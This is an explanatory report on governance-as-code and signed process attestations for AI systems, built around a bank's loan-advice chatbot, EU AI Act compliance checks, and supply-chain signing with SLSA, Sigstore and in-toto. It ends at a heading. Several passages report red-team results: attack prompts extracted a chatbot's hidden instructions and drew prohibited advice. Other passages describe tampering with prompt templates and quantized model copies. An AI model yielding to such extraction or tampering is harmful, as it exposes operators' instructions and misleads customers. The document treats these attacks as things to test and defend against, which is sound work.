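# What governance-as-code and process attestations can establish about AI system safety

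## What are governance-as-code and process attestations?

Governance-as-code means writing governance rules as machine-readable checks that run automatically when an organisation builds, releases or uses an AI system. A line in a policy document, such as "test every model for bias before launch", becomes a program that looks for the test result and blocks the launch if it finds none. A process attestation is a signed statement that a named person or machine carried out a named step on a named object, for instance a security scan of a particular model file. The two usually appear together because automatic checks need reliable records. Both came into AI from software engineering, and supporters offer them as evidence that a company has its AI systems under control.

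### One release, step by step

Suppose a bank runs an AI adviser that answers customers' questions about loans and savings. The adviser combines a language model from an outside supplier, which the bank has trained further on its own example answers, with an index of the bank's documents, from which the software fetches relevant passages for each question. To release a new version, the bank must put it through a pipeline, the automated sequence of steps that turns data, code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) into a released system. Each check that the bank requires along the way is a control.

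The pipeline starts with the training data. A rule might require every example answer to carry its author's name and the date of a quality review, and software can enforce this by rejecting any example with either field empty. This step produces a signed list of the files and the verdict on each. Real systems have such gaps. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, examined a similar working advisory chatbot that handled 12,000 queries a day. A third of the 42,000 expert examples in its training data came from a contractor with no documented quality process.

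The next step is training. A rule lets the training job read only files that passed the data check and run only code that a second engineer has reviewed. The signed record lists what went in and which model file came out. This gives the model file its provenance, the record of where an object came from and which steps and inputs produced it.

Engineers identify files in such a record by cryptographic hash rather than by name, since anyone can put a different file under the same name. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the string has 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives an entirely different one, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file that matches the first one's hash. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and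 ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes a design in which software hashes the pieces of the dataset, the preparation scripts, the settings and the trained weights, then hashes those hashes together into a single value that changes if any of the ingredients change.

The bank then tests the trained adviser on a fixed set of questions and a fixed set of attacks, which are prompts that testers wrote to make it misbehave. The rule sets pass marks, such as at most 4% wrong answers and at least 95% of attacks resisted. The control stores its result as an evidence record, tied to the exact versions of the model, the document index and the question set. Nobody had tested Paul and Nandy's chatbot against attacks before their audit. Their suite of 200 attacks extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions 23% of the time and drew out advice that the operators had prohibited 8% of the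 time.

The rule might require approval from a person, such as a risk officer who took no part in the training, who digitally signs a statement containing the hash of the release. The officer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the hash of the statement to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key was used to sign exactly this statement, and the check fails if even one character has changed since.

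All the records go to the deployment gate, the point in a pipeline where a release or an action waits until its checks have passed. The gate hands them to a policy engine, software that evaluates written rules against facts about a system and returns "allow" or "deny". Open Policy Agent is a common one, with its own rule language, Rego. The program that asked for the decision has to enforce it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) sets out the order of work for a gate on code that AI agents write. The gate checks each signature against a list of authorised signers, independently obtains the object's hash and matches it with the one in the record, and verifies the hash of every log that the record cites. It compares the record's contents with the rules only after these checks. A missing record blocks the release. This is easy to misconfigure. GitHub, the code-hosting service,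 counts a required check that reports "skipped" as satisfied, so the evidence check has to fail outright when it finds no record.

Once the adviser is live, one rule could require every answer to leave a log entry with the model version, the passages fetched and the settings in force. Another could require any request for a large loan to go to a human colleague before the adviser acts on it. The settings belong in the log because language models pick their words partly at random. The operators of Paul and Nandy's chatbot did not record for each request the setting that controls this randomness, so two customers could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, with no record to tell the two cases apart. Kainan and Hershman's record format also covers support cases that an AI agent handles alone. The signed record identifies the agent software, an accountable owner and, by hash, the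 session log.

### What the signature covers

SLSA's *Software attestations* describes the standard model, in which an attestation has a subject (the object, normally identified by its hash), a predicate (the information about that object) and an envelope that carries the signature. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that also grades build provenance by levels. The older practice was to sign the file itself. A bare signature conveys one bit of information, so signer and reader have to agree separately on whether it means, say, "we made this" or "this is fit for use". An attestation states the claim explicitly. For the adviser, it might state that the model file with this hash resisted 96% of attack set version 3, and be signed by the bank's test server.

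According to Kainan and Hershman, a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it. The statement may still omit relevant facts or contain false ones. For example, if an engineer loads the wrong attack set onto the test server, the server will sign a false statement and every check on the signature will succeed.

Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement identifying the program it is running. Despite the similar name, it is a separate technique from process attestation.

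### Where the approach came from

The "as code" part of governance-as-code comes from server management. According to TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk*, engineers about a decade ago stopped configuring machines by hand and began writing the desired state in a file, keeping it under version control, and letting software apply it continuously. They called this infrastructure as code. The practice spread to security settings, compliance duties and access policies, and *Understanding Everything as Code* (Wei, Madhavji and Steinbacher, 2025) counts 25 such practices. Policy as code is the closest ancestor of governance-as-code. It appeals to teams because they can version, test and roll back a rule like any other code.

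Signed process records come from software supply-chain security, which aims to stop attackers from tampering with programs between author and user. In in-toto, a system from 2019, each actor in the chain signs a record of its own step. A verifier then compares those records with a plan of the intended steps, as *SoK* (2024), a study of the field's security designs, explains. In-toto by itself does not connect a signing key to a person or organisation; Sigstore, a later project, ties keys to identities that people already hold. Governments took an interest after the SolarWinds attack of 2020. The US government later required its software suppliers to attest to secure development practices on a standard form, according to *Software De-Simplified*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for producers to use a secure key to sign attestations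 about their build processes and component lists, as *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) notes.

These tools seemed to fill a gap in AI governance. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, most of them from after 2023, and describe a field that had long relied on ethical principles and documentation checklists, with little guidance for the engineers building the systems. Machine-learning systems are also difficult to govern because their behaviour depends on data and can get worse after release without any crash or error message, so a single check before launch becomes outdated. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) addresses these problems with a method that uses language models to turn policy documents into rules that engineers can run.

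AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, have increased this demand. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a machine-readable file of allowed and denied actions for each agent, arguing that without one, organisations govern their agents inconsistently and struggle to demonstrate compliance. Kainan and Hershman's concern is accountability, because a reviewer can question a human programmer months later but cannot question an agent once its session has ended. The EU AI Act adds to the demand by requiring logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. These duties were postponed and now begin to apply on 2 December 2027. Several teams have translated rules from the Act into code.

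### Five claims about the same release

A reader might draw several conclusions from a full set of signed records for the bank's new release, and the records support some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Example for the adviser | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | This model file came out of the bank's own training job | A provenance record with a matching hash |
| Execution | The bank ran the attack test on this file | A signed record from the test server |
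| Result | The adviser resisted 96% of the attacks | The scores, with the version of the attack set |
| Behaviour | It gives sound answers to questions that nobody tested | Wider testing, and monitoring in use |
| Outcome | Customers do not take on ruinous debts because of it | Complaints, missed repayments, a comparison with customers who did not use it |

If the provenance record is accurate, a matching hash shows where the file came from. The hash would be the same whether or not anyone had tested the file, so a separate record has to show that the test ran. That record would be just as valid if the adviser had failed the test, so the rule at the gate also has to check the score.

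Inferring behaviour from a result is a different kind of problem, because a score describes one set of questions on one day with one document index. The operators of Paul and Nandy's chatbot rebuilt its index three times in six weeks. Over that time, its rate of made-up answers on a fixed 500-question test rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, although rebuilding an index does not change the model's weights. At those rates, the adviser would have passed under the bank's 4% limit at the start and failed at the end, but the signed record of the pass would still have been genuine.

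Outcomes depend on what customers do with advice as well as on the advice itself. A customer can avoid a loss by ignoring bad advice, or lose money by misreading good advice. Nirujan and colleagues give the example of hospitals, where a correct warning from an AI system may lead doctors to prevent the predicted event, so the warning looks mistaken in the data.

Evidence for origin, execution and result is process evidence, which concerns how people built, checked and approved a system. Outcome evidence concerns what the system did in use and what harm followed. The bank could collect outcome evidence without any process evidence by counting complaints, but it would then struggle to work out which version had given the advice customers complained about. This is a practical reason to want provenance even when the main worry is harm.

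### What supporters promise and critics fear

The first promise of governance-as-code is consistency. Kassem, Banks and colleagues (2025), in *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*, expect coded policies to bring automation, a single interpretation of each rule and fewer human errors across many organisations. This is plausible for rules about plain facts, such as whether the right people have signed. However, code will apply a badly chosen pass mark just as consistently as a good one.

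Supporters also promise more current evidence. The operators of Paul and Nandy's chatbot audited it by hand every quarter and never updated its documentation after the index changed, while a rule that compared the index's hash with the one from the last assessment caught the first rebuild. The third attraction is that audits take less time. Paul and Nandy report that their coded checks on the same chatbot reproduced all eight findings of a 72-hour manual audit in 18 hours, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures the software had flagged. However, these figures come from a single system, and the people reporting them built the tool.

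Evidence from ordinary use is limited. Many of the 44 studies in Nirujan and colleagues' review propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic production settings. One examined 85 open-source projects that already used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their developers routinely logged training scores and system performance but rarely logged fairness results, so even a good policy engine would have had little fairness data to check.

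Critics fear that organisations will mistake the paperwork for safety. The US government came to a similar view of its own supplier form, in which suppliers vouched for themselves. When the White House budget director withdrew the policy behind the form in January 2026, he called its accounting processes "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that they had put compliance ahead of genuine investment in security (Vought, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*). Agencies may still use the form if they choose. Machine-signed records are less burdensome, since software produces them with little effort per release, but they do not answer the objection that the processes are unproven.

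A dispute over the start-up Delve, which automates compliance work, illustrates the fear. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the company of giving clients fake security certificates. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reported that Delve denies this and says an attacker stole and misrepresented its data. Whoever is right, Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* sensibly warns that readers of such reports may mistake an audit of past controls for an assurance about security today. Signatures would not have settled the dispute, because a company willing to invent evidence can also sign it, but they would have recorded who vouched for what, and when.

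Paul and Nandy name "misplaced confidence" as the main risk of their own framework. They write that a passing pipeline certifies only the criteria someone encoded, with the thresholds someone chose. Some questions are left out of the code altogether, and TechTarget lists among them whether a system counts as high-risk and how to weigh its effects on people's fundamental rights.

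## How does a written rule become a check that software can run?

Somebody has to restate the rule as a comparison between facts that software can look up. A policy might require the bank to reassess its adviser "whenever it changes materially", but a policy engine cannot apply this until a person has decided which changes count, where the pipeline records them and what should happen if the record is missing. Some rules can be restated in a few minutes without losing any meaning, but others leave open questions that the programmer ends up settling.

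### A simple rule in policy code

Take the bank's document index, which changes whenever the bank updates its documents. In Rego, a rule that holds back any release whose index differs from the one last assessed could look like this:

```
package release

deny contains msg if {
    not input.index.hash == input.last_assessment.index_hash
    msg := "index has changed: reassess before release"
}
```

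Here `input` is the facts that the pipeline passes to the policy engine. The first line inside the braces compares the hash of the current index with the hash stored at the last assessment. If they differ, the engine adds the message to a collection called `deny`, and the gate holds the release if that collection contains anything. Paul and Nandy caught their chatbot's first index rebuild with a criterion that works on the same principle.

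Putting `not` in front of a test for equality blocks a release both when the hashes differ and when one is missing. The more natural rule, "deny if the two hashes differ", would let a release with no index hash pass. When a value is missing, Rego treats the comparison as undefined, neither true nor false, and a rule with an undefined condition does nothing.

*An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule that requires every new server on Amazon's cloud to carry an "Env" label, for auditing and cost tracking. The rule flags any server without the label, but it would accept a wrong or even empty value because it tests only whether the label is present. To check that the label is accurate, the software would need an independent record to compare it with.

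Most policy code in public projects is of this kind. Foalem and colleagues classified a sample of policy files from 399 open-source projects and found that 65.4% dealt with security, such as who may access what, and 21.3% with compliance, often with formats and required settings. Only six of the projects ran machine-learning pipelines, and one was an AI research project. Companies may well keep AI rules in private code that the study could not cover, but these tools were clearly developed around server settings.

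### From the AI Act to 43 criteria

Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act contain the technical duties for high-risk systems. Paul and Nandy considered whether an engineering team could implement each article as written for a system built on a language model, and recorded seven gaps where it could not. For example, Article 9 requires continuous risk management, but the Act requires a new formal assessment only after a "substantial modification", and a rebuilt index or an edited prompt may not count as one.

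The written rules are turned into 43 pass-or-fail criteria in six modules. Nine criteria cover robustness, eight cover risk management, and five cover output monitoring. Data records, human oversight and logging have seven each. Each run stores its result under the relevant Article, along with any number the verdict depended on.

Even a trivial criterion can depend on a legal decision. The Act requires documentation of training data. Paul and Nandy take this to mean that the supplier of a language model must publish a summary of its training data, while a company using the model, such as the bank, documents only what it controls, such as its own example answers and its index. Without that interpretation, an engineer might conclude that the bank must document everything the model learned from, which the bank has never had access to. Paul and Nandy's criterion checks that the supplier's summary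 exists and is machine-readable. This is easy to code only because someone had already worked out which company must document what. The check would also pass a summary that was inaccurate or too thin to be useful.

### Words that are vague on purpose

The harder cases involve what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called open texture. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains Hart's view that a general rule has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of doubt" around it. A ban on vehicles in the park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank used as a war memorial. Some of this vagueness is deliberate. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that words like "reasonable" leave room for context and changing social norms. Code leaves no such room, which is why *Blockchain Technology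 as a Regulatory Technology* (2018) argues that a coded rule is always more specific and less flexible than the law it implements.

Making a rule specific can do harm if the specific version is wrong, as it was in Australia's "robodebt" scheme. Entitlement to certain welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The scheme's software instead spread the person's annual income evenly over the year and raised a debt if the averages did not fit the payments. Someone who had worked for six months and then claimed benefits for six could appear to owe money. The government later conceded that such debts had no legal basis. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues list other harms from flawed translations of law into software, including the loss of children's healthcare and fraud charges against innocent people.

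### "Appropriate" becomes a threshold

Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It gives no number, and a gate needs one. In Paul and Nandy's framework, the provider works out its own number from three inputs:

**threshold = max(floor, claimed baseline − tolerated loss)**

The baseline is the level of robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation, for example the share of attacks the system resists. The tolerated loss is how far the provider will let performance fall below that claim. The floor is a minimum for the field, which Paul and Nandy would take from a published benchmark or, once one exists, an official standard. A release passes if its measured score reaches the threshold.

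Suppose the floor is 0.90, the bank claims 0.95 and it tolerates a loss of 0.03. Subtracting the loss from the claim gives 0.92, which is above the floor, so the threshold is 0.92. If the bank had claimed only 0.91, the subtraction would give 0.88, which is below the floor, so the threshold would be 0.90. If the adviser resists 91% of attacks in the test, it fails with the claim of 0.95 and passes with the claim of 0.91.

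A provider that claims less therefore faces a lower threshold, down to the floor of 0.90. With these figures, any claim of 0.93 or less reaches that floor. The provider can also lower the threshold by tolerating a larger loss. A tolerated loss of 0.05 would bring it down to 0.90 even with the 0.95 claim.

The formula still has some value because it holds a provider to its own claims and catches a system that has become worse than its documentation. Buyers and assessors can also see when a provider's claim is low. But whether the threshold is appropriate for people seeking advice about loans depends mostly on the floor, which is the input with the weakest basis. A benchmark shows how other models scored, but somebody still has to decide what score is good enough for this use.

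The framework also tests whether the declared threshold is at least as high as the floor. This test cannot fail if software calculated the threshold from the formula, because the formula takes the larger of the floor and another number. The test is useful only when someone typed in the threshold by hand.

Paul and Nandy include all three inputs and their sources in the evidence record, so an assessor can dispute them. They do not claim that this removes the subjectivity, but it is much better than a constant hidden in a script. Oddly, their paper omits the three inputs for their own chatbot. The chatbot gave prohibited advice in response to 8% of attacks, which they count as a failure. Resisting 92% of attacks would have just passed in the example above, so their threshold was presumably stricter, but a reader cannot tell by how much or why. The source of the baseline is also unclear, as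 the operators had never tested the chatbot against attacks.

### "Possible biases" become eight measurements

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data "in view of possible biases". An engineer can check a system that accepts or rejects loan applications by comparing acceptance rates between groups, but a system that writes advice has no such rate. Paul and Nandy look for bias in how the advice is framed, using eight features that software can calculate from the text as a stand-in for framing.

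| Feature | What the software measures |
|---|---|
| Tone of the recommendation | Positive or negative sentiment |
| Attitude to risk | Words of caution against words about opportunity |
| Certainty | Frequency of hedging words such as "may" |
| Strength of the recommendation | Number of direct instructions |
| Reading level | A school-grade formula |
| Density of claims | Assertions per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) |
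| Qualification | Frequency of disclaimers and refusals |
| Use of numbers | Explicit figures offered |

The test keeps the customer's question the same and changes one detail that implies an age band, income bracket, region or gender. For the bank's adviser, one version of a question about fixing a mortgage rate might mention a first job and another a pension. Software scores each answer on the eight features, and standard statistical tests then check whether the scores differ between groups by more than chance would explain. Kruskal–Wallis, which compares rankings, covers features on a continuous scale, and chi-squared covers categories.

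At the usual 5% significance level, eight independent tests on a perfectly even-handed system would produce at least one false alarm about 34% of the time. To limit these false alarms, Paul and Nandy apply the Holm correction, which sets a threshold of about 0.006 (0.05 divided by 8) for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. The criterion passes only if no feature shows a significant difference after this correction.

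On 500 questions to the chatbot, three of the eight features varied with the customer's implied background. The strongest effects were on how cautious and how forceful the advice was. Nobody had looked for this variation before the audit.

The test has a serious weakness as a pass-or-fail rule, though, because it treats the absence of a significant difference as a pass, and small samples rarely produce significant differences. A provider who asked 20 questions would pass much more easily than one who asked 500. The framework reports the size of each difference, and a better rule might set a maximum difference and a minimum number of questions.

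The test may also flag differences that are not biases. A good adviser should probably be more cautious about a risky investment with someone about to retire than with a 25-year-old, but the test would flag this as well as an unjustified difference between men and women. None of the eight features measures whether the advice is correct, so an adviser could give one group worse advice in the same tone and pass. Paul and Nandy accept that the test will miss biases its features do not measure.

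The measurement also departs somewhat from the legal text, because the eight features describe the system's answers, while Article 10 is about examining the data. Measuring the answers may well be more useful, since they are what affects customers, but a provider could pass the test without examining its data.

### What two case studies showed

Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two systems in commercial use and compared the results with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. For the advisory chatbot, the software matched the audit's eight findings in a quarter of the time. These included the failures already described and three edits that the operators had made to the chatbot's prompt template in eight weeks without a compliance review. The operators' risk register listed 14 risks, but none covered the chatbot's ability to reason through regulations in several steps, which the original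 model had lacked.

The other system wrote 3,500 pieces of marketing copy a day, and here the software reproduced all four of the audit's findings:

- The text carried no machine-readable mark to show that AI had generated it.
- Descriptions of beauty products varied with customer demographics.
- The company had trained the system on 18 months of old copy without recording which products or audiences dominated it.
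- The safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful text but let through 34% of 150 test claims that were technically true and still misleading.

Whether a system meets a threshold depends heavily on the test used. With a pass mark of 95%, the filter would pass comfortably on one set of examples and fail badly on the other.

The checks added about 45 minutes to each run of the chatbot's pipeline, 32 of them for robustness tests. That is a modest delay for most releases. Paul and Nandy don't report how long it took to write the 43 criteria, although a company could reuse them across many releases.

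The software's findings matched those of a manual audit exactly, but the comparison covered only two systems. The paper gives no count of false alarms, and it does not make clear whether the criteria were final before anyone knew what the auditors had found. If they were not, the perfect match is less surprising. The software and the auditors were also both looking for gaps in compliance with the Act, so both could have missed a danger the Act does not cover.

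Identifying a gap also depends on how the law is read. Paul and Nandy classify the marketing system as limited-risk, yet they base three of its four findings on Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply to high-risk systems. Under that classification, the three findings are not breaches, though they may still be bad practice. They acknowledge that reasonable people will disagree about such readings until courts and official standards settle them.

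Nobody measured harm in either case. The closest measure is the chatbot's rate of made-up answers, which rose from 3.2% to 7.1% after the index rebuilds. A rise that large on 500 questions is unlikely to be due to chance. (7.1% of 500 is 35.5 answers, so the figure is presumably an average over several runs.) But the prompt edits may have happened in the same weeks, and the paper does not separate their effect from that of the rebuilds. It also does not report whether any customer lost money by acting on a made-up answer.

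### Are 50 answers a day too few to review?

One of the eight findings concerns Article 14, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. Paul and Nandy test this by calculating the sample needed to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. The chatbot's team reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4%, which Paul and Nandy report was far too few.

On one natural reading, it did not. If 5% of answers are faulty, the chance that 50 random answers include no faulty one is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, so the team would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one. Reading 59 answers would raise this above 95%. The share of traffic sampled hardly matters, since the chance is about the same whether the 50 answers are drawn from 12,000 or 12 million.

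Other readings of the same criterion require far more work:

| Aim of the review | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Catch at least one fault if 5% of answers are faulty, with 95% probability | 59 |
| Notice a rise in the fault rate from 4% to 9%, four times out of five | about 130 |
| Estimate the fault rate to within 5 percentage points, whatever it is | about 380 |

The team was either nine or several hundred answers short, depending on the test. Paul and Nandy do not report the number their criterion produced. A programmer still has to choose among several tests that fit the description "a 5% deviation at 95% confidence."

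Article 14 also requires that people be able to intervene, which none of the three tests checks. By the time a reviewer reads a sampled answer, the customer has already received it. A larger sample would improve the team's estimate of how often the chatbot goes wrong, but reviewers would still see each mistake too late to stop it.

### What other tools encode

Several tools in the 44 studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed stop a model from moving to the next stage until the required evidence exists and passes verification. One of them, GovernAI, quarantines or withdraws a model that breaches a fairness limit or meets too many unfamiliar inputs. Another design requires fairness tests and a person's approval for a high-risk model, but lighter checks for a low-risk one. The studies cover human oversight less than fairness or record-keeping, and few provide a concrete way to assign responsibility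 or bring a person's decision into the pipeline.

The tools also cluster late in a model's life. In the review's map, 34 of the studies have a mechanism at deployment and 30 at monitoring, but only one has a mechanism at data labelling. Some faults start at labelling, as with the contractor's share of the chatbot's training examples, and a check at deployment can find them only after the company has paid for the training.

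Nirujan and colleagues describe a "policy-to-code gap": many tools still need a person to turn a broad principle into a specific rule or threshold, and people interpret the same principle differently. Using a language model as the judge does not remove the problem, since one study in the review found that such a judge could change its verdict when the researchers only rearranged the prompts and examples.

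A minority of the studies went beyond prototypes. One of these describes Assess-AI, a registry that monitors medical-imaging AI at several healthcare facilities. It compares the AI's output with diagnoses extracted from radiologists' reports, and staff investigate the disagreements. This is continuous monitoring with human review, unlike a gate that returns "allow" or "deny". Uptake among ordinary developers looks weak, since a study of 53,925 open-source repositories found that simple experiment-tracking tools were much more common than tools for checking a model after release.

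These counts are approximate. The reviewers first decided independently which full papers qualified, and their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They settled the differences by discussion.

### Which rules to hand to software

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that, according to Australian commentators, only prescriptive rules are easy to code, and a person has to decide wherever the law calls for judgement. Rules about whether a document exists, a version matches or the right person has signed are good candidates for code, and software can check them more reliably than a tired reviewer can. Kassem and colleagues build their policy engine around this sort of evidence, such as signatures, proof of identity and proof of payment.

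The AI Act's process requirements are not always easy to code. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 66 verification activities. Of these, 53 concern process, such as documents, procedures and responsibilities, and 13 test how something performs. Software can carry out some of the process activities, such as verifying that the company tracks dataset versions. Another process activity is to assess whether the system's design aligns with fundamental rights. Software could confirm that someone had filed this assessment, but compliance with the Act depends on whether the assessment is right.

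Yes-or-no questions can require judgement too. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tools that help companies work out their duties under the Act. Ten cover the rules on which systems the Act prohibits or treats as high-risk, while only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15. Risk classification is therefore the task these checkers automate most often, but Paul and Nandy would keep it for people. They leave it out of their framework because they consider it a legal judgement.

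The results suggest that their caution is justified. One checker, the TÜV Risk Navigator, returned "prohibited" as soon as a user selected real-time biometric identification. The ban covers only remote identification in public places for law enforcement, and a competing tool's question correctly included those limits. A company with a lawful private use had to give the TÜV tool a false answer to continue. Another checker, built on a language model, classed the same system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. Tao and colleagues found no tool among the 12 that explicitly checked users' answers before drawing a legal conclusion, so a user could reword a description until the result was favourable.

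Some of the loss is avoidable. In *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (2021), Witt, Huggins and colleagues had legally trained people encode Australian legislation over two weeks. The preliminary results suggest that coders should agree on the key legal terms before they start coding alone. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a "paired" method, which places the code beside the original provision and leaves the provision's wording and ordinary legal meaning unchanged. At the bank, the policy would keep the word "appropriate" and list 0.92 next to it as the current interpretation, along with who chose it and why. A pass would then mean that the adviser had reached 0.92, and an assessor who thought that too low for loan advice would know whom to ask.

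## What does a signed record of origin prove?

The gate can check only the facts that the pipeline gives it. Before it compares the adviser's test scores with a threshold, it has to confirm that the model file up for release came from the bank's own training job. The bank relies on a signed provenance record for this. Software companies have used such records for years, so the methods are fairly mature and some of their failures are publicly known. In May 2026 an attacker released 84 malicious versions of popular software packages, with valid signatures and accurate provenance.

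### What the record contains

Many tools write these records in the in-toto format. A simplified record for the adviser's model file might look like this:

```
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "adviser-model",
    "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c41..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "build provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "builder": "bank training platform",
    "workflow": "train-adviser, main branch",
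    "inputs": ["base model 77b0d2...", "example answers c3e85a..."]
  }
}
```

Besides the subject and predicate, the format has a `predicateType`, which gives the kind of claim. A test result would have the same outer structure with a different type and different contents. According to the documentation of DevGuard, a software-security tool, the envelope around the statement also carries a label for how to read the statement and can hold more than one signature.

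Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches a record to a file only by hash, and the name is optional. A record may list hashes of the same file from several hash functions, and a match on any one of them is enough. The verifier therefore has to reject outdated functions, or an attacker could exploit the weakest hash on the list.

The list of inputs deserves more caution than the hash. SLSA's specification, which defines the usual format for build provenance, requires only a "best effort" to list dependencies, even at its highest build level. If the bank's training job downloaded an extra dataset halfway through, the record might not include it. The specification also lets the job itself supply the hash of its output. Even without this allowance, a job could download a finished file and copy it to the output folder. A valid record can therefore show a model file coming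 out of the training job when no training took place. Somebody has to read the job's code to rule that out.

### How Sigstore ties a signature to a build

A signature is useful only if the reader knows who controls the key. Companies used to keep one signing key for years, and anyone who stole it could sign as the company. Sigstore, the open-source project that links signatures to existing identities, avoids long-lived keys. For an automated build, the process in Sigstore's *Overview* runs roughly as follows:

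1. The build machine gets an identity token from the service that runs it, such as GitHub. The token identifies the repository and the workflow, which is the script of automated steps.
2. The machine creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one, with the token, to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page, the certificate is valid for ten minutes.
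4. The machine signs the record and throws the private key away.
5. The hash, signature and certificate go into Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

To verify the record, a person checks that the signature matches the certificate, that the certificate comes from Fulcio and names the expected workflow, and that the log contains the entry. Most people will check the record long after the certificate has expired, so they rely on the log entry as evidence that the signing happened during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. A project can also monitor the log for signatures it did not make.

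Sigstore's *Security model* states that Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity. An intruder who obtains a workflow's token can therefore sign as that workflow until the token expires.

### What the SLSA levels require

SLSA grades builds by how hard it would be to falsify their provenance.

| Build level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
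| 1 | The build platform produces provenance automatically, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the code |
| 2 | A hosted platform produces and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing secrets out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

Level 1 records are trivial to forge. At level 2, an outsider can no longer publish an impostor package with provenance from the real project, which is a useful guarantee. But the steps inside the build are still under the control of whoever can influence the project's pipeline, and level 2 sets no minimum strength for the barrier between those steps and the record. Level 3 does. It also forbids one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses. (A cache is a store of files that one build leaves behind to save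 the next one time.)

The level is a property of the platform, so a reader cannot work it out from the signature. Somebody has to assess the platform, and the verifier then keeps a list of the builders it trusts and the highest level it trusts each one to meet. The level also covers only one build, so the bank could run its training job at level 3 but start from a supplier's model that has no provenance.

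Version 1.2 of the specification added a source track, which covers how the code was written and approved before the build. At source level 1, the organisation keeps its code under version control. Level 2 adds a permanent history, with a signed record of each change, and level 3 adds evidence that the organisation's own rules were in force throughout. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change. The bank's rule that a second engineer must review training code corresponds to level 4.

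SLSA's review rules are stricter than a typical company policy. Approval applies to the final version of a change, so any edit made during review must also be reviewed. If an organisation switches the rule off, even for a day, it must restart its claim to continuous enforcement. It may, however, exempt trusted bots from review. SLSA doesn't cover code quality or malicious producers. The record is the same whether two engineers read every line of a change or skim it and miss a backdoor.

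### Signing weights and listing ingredients

Model signing applies this method to AI. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, from the foundation that backs Sigstore, defines a signature over the hashes of the files in a model's folder. NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue this way, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still manual. *Sentry* (2025) uses Sigstore's signed format for datasets as well as models.

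An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its datasets and base model. The list may be incomplete even if it is signed. CycloneDX ML-BOM is one standard format for it. SLSA compares a software bill of materials to the ingredients label on food, and its own requirements to the hygiene rules and sealed lids that make the label credible.

Some gaps come from what people choose to sign. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that many signers cover only the weights or the packaged program and leave out the templates and settings files that come with them. A template is the text that software wraps around each user's question. Someone who edits it can change the adviser's answers while the signature on the weights stays valid. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs closes this gap.

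The connection between data and weights is harder to secure. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is no efficient way to cryptographically bind attestations about training data to the resulting model. The bank can put the hashes of its example answers and its model in one signed record, but a reader must still trust the signer's claim that the model was trained on those answers.

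Many people also run a file that the model's developer never signed. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, they download a quantized copy, usually made by a third party, in which each weight has been rounded to about four bits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the developer's signature on the original can't be used to tell a faithful copy from a doctored one. The third party could sign the copy, but it could sign a doctored copy just as easily.

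Liu and Tsai also compared what the signing and record-keeping standards cover. A draft standard for recording a model's life cycle includes hashes of the original, the copy and the conversion tool. The copy's weights also depend on the computing environment and on a calibration file, which holds statistics that guide the rounding. None of the specifications they examined requires a record tying the copy to its calibration file, and the environment is recorded at most indirectly, through the tool's hash.

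### The TanStack compromise

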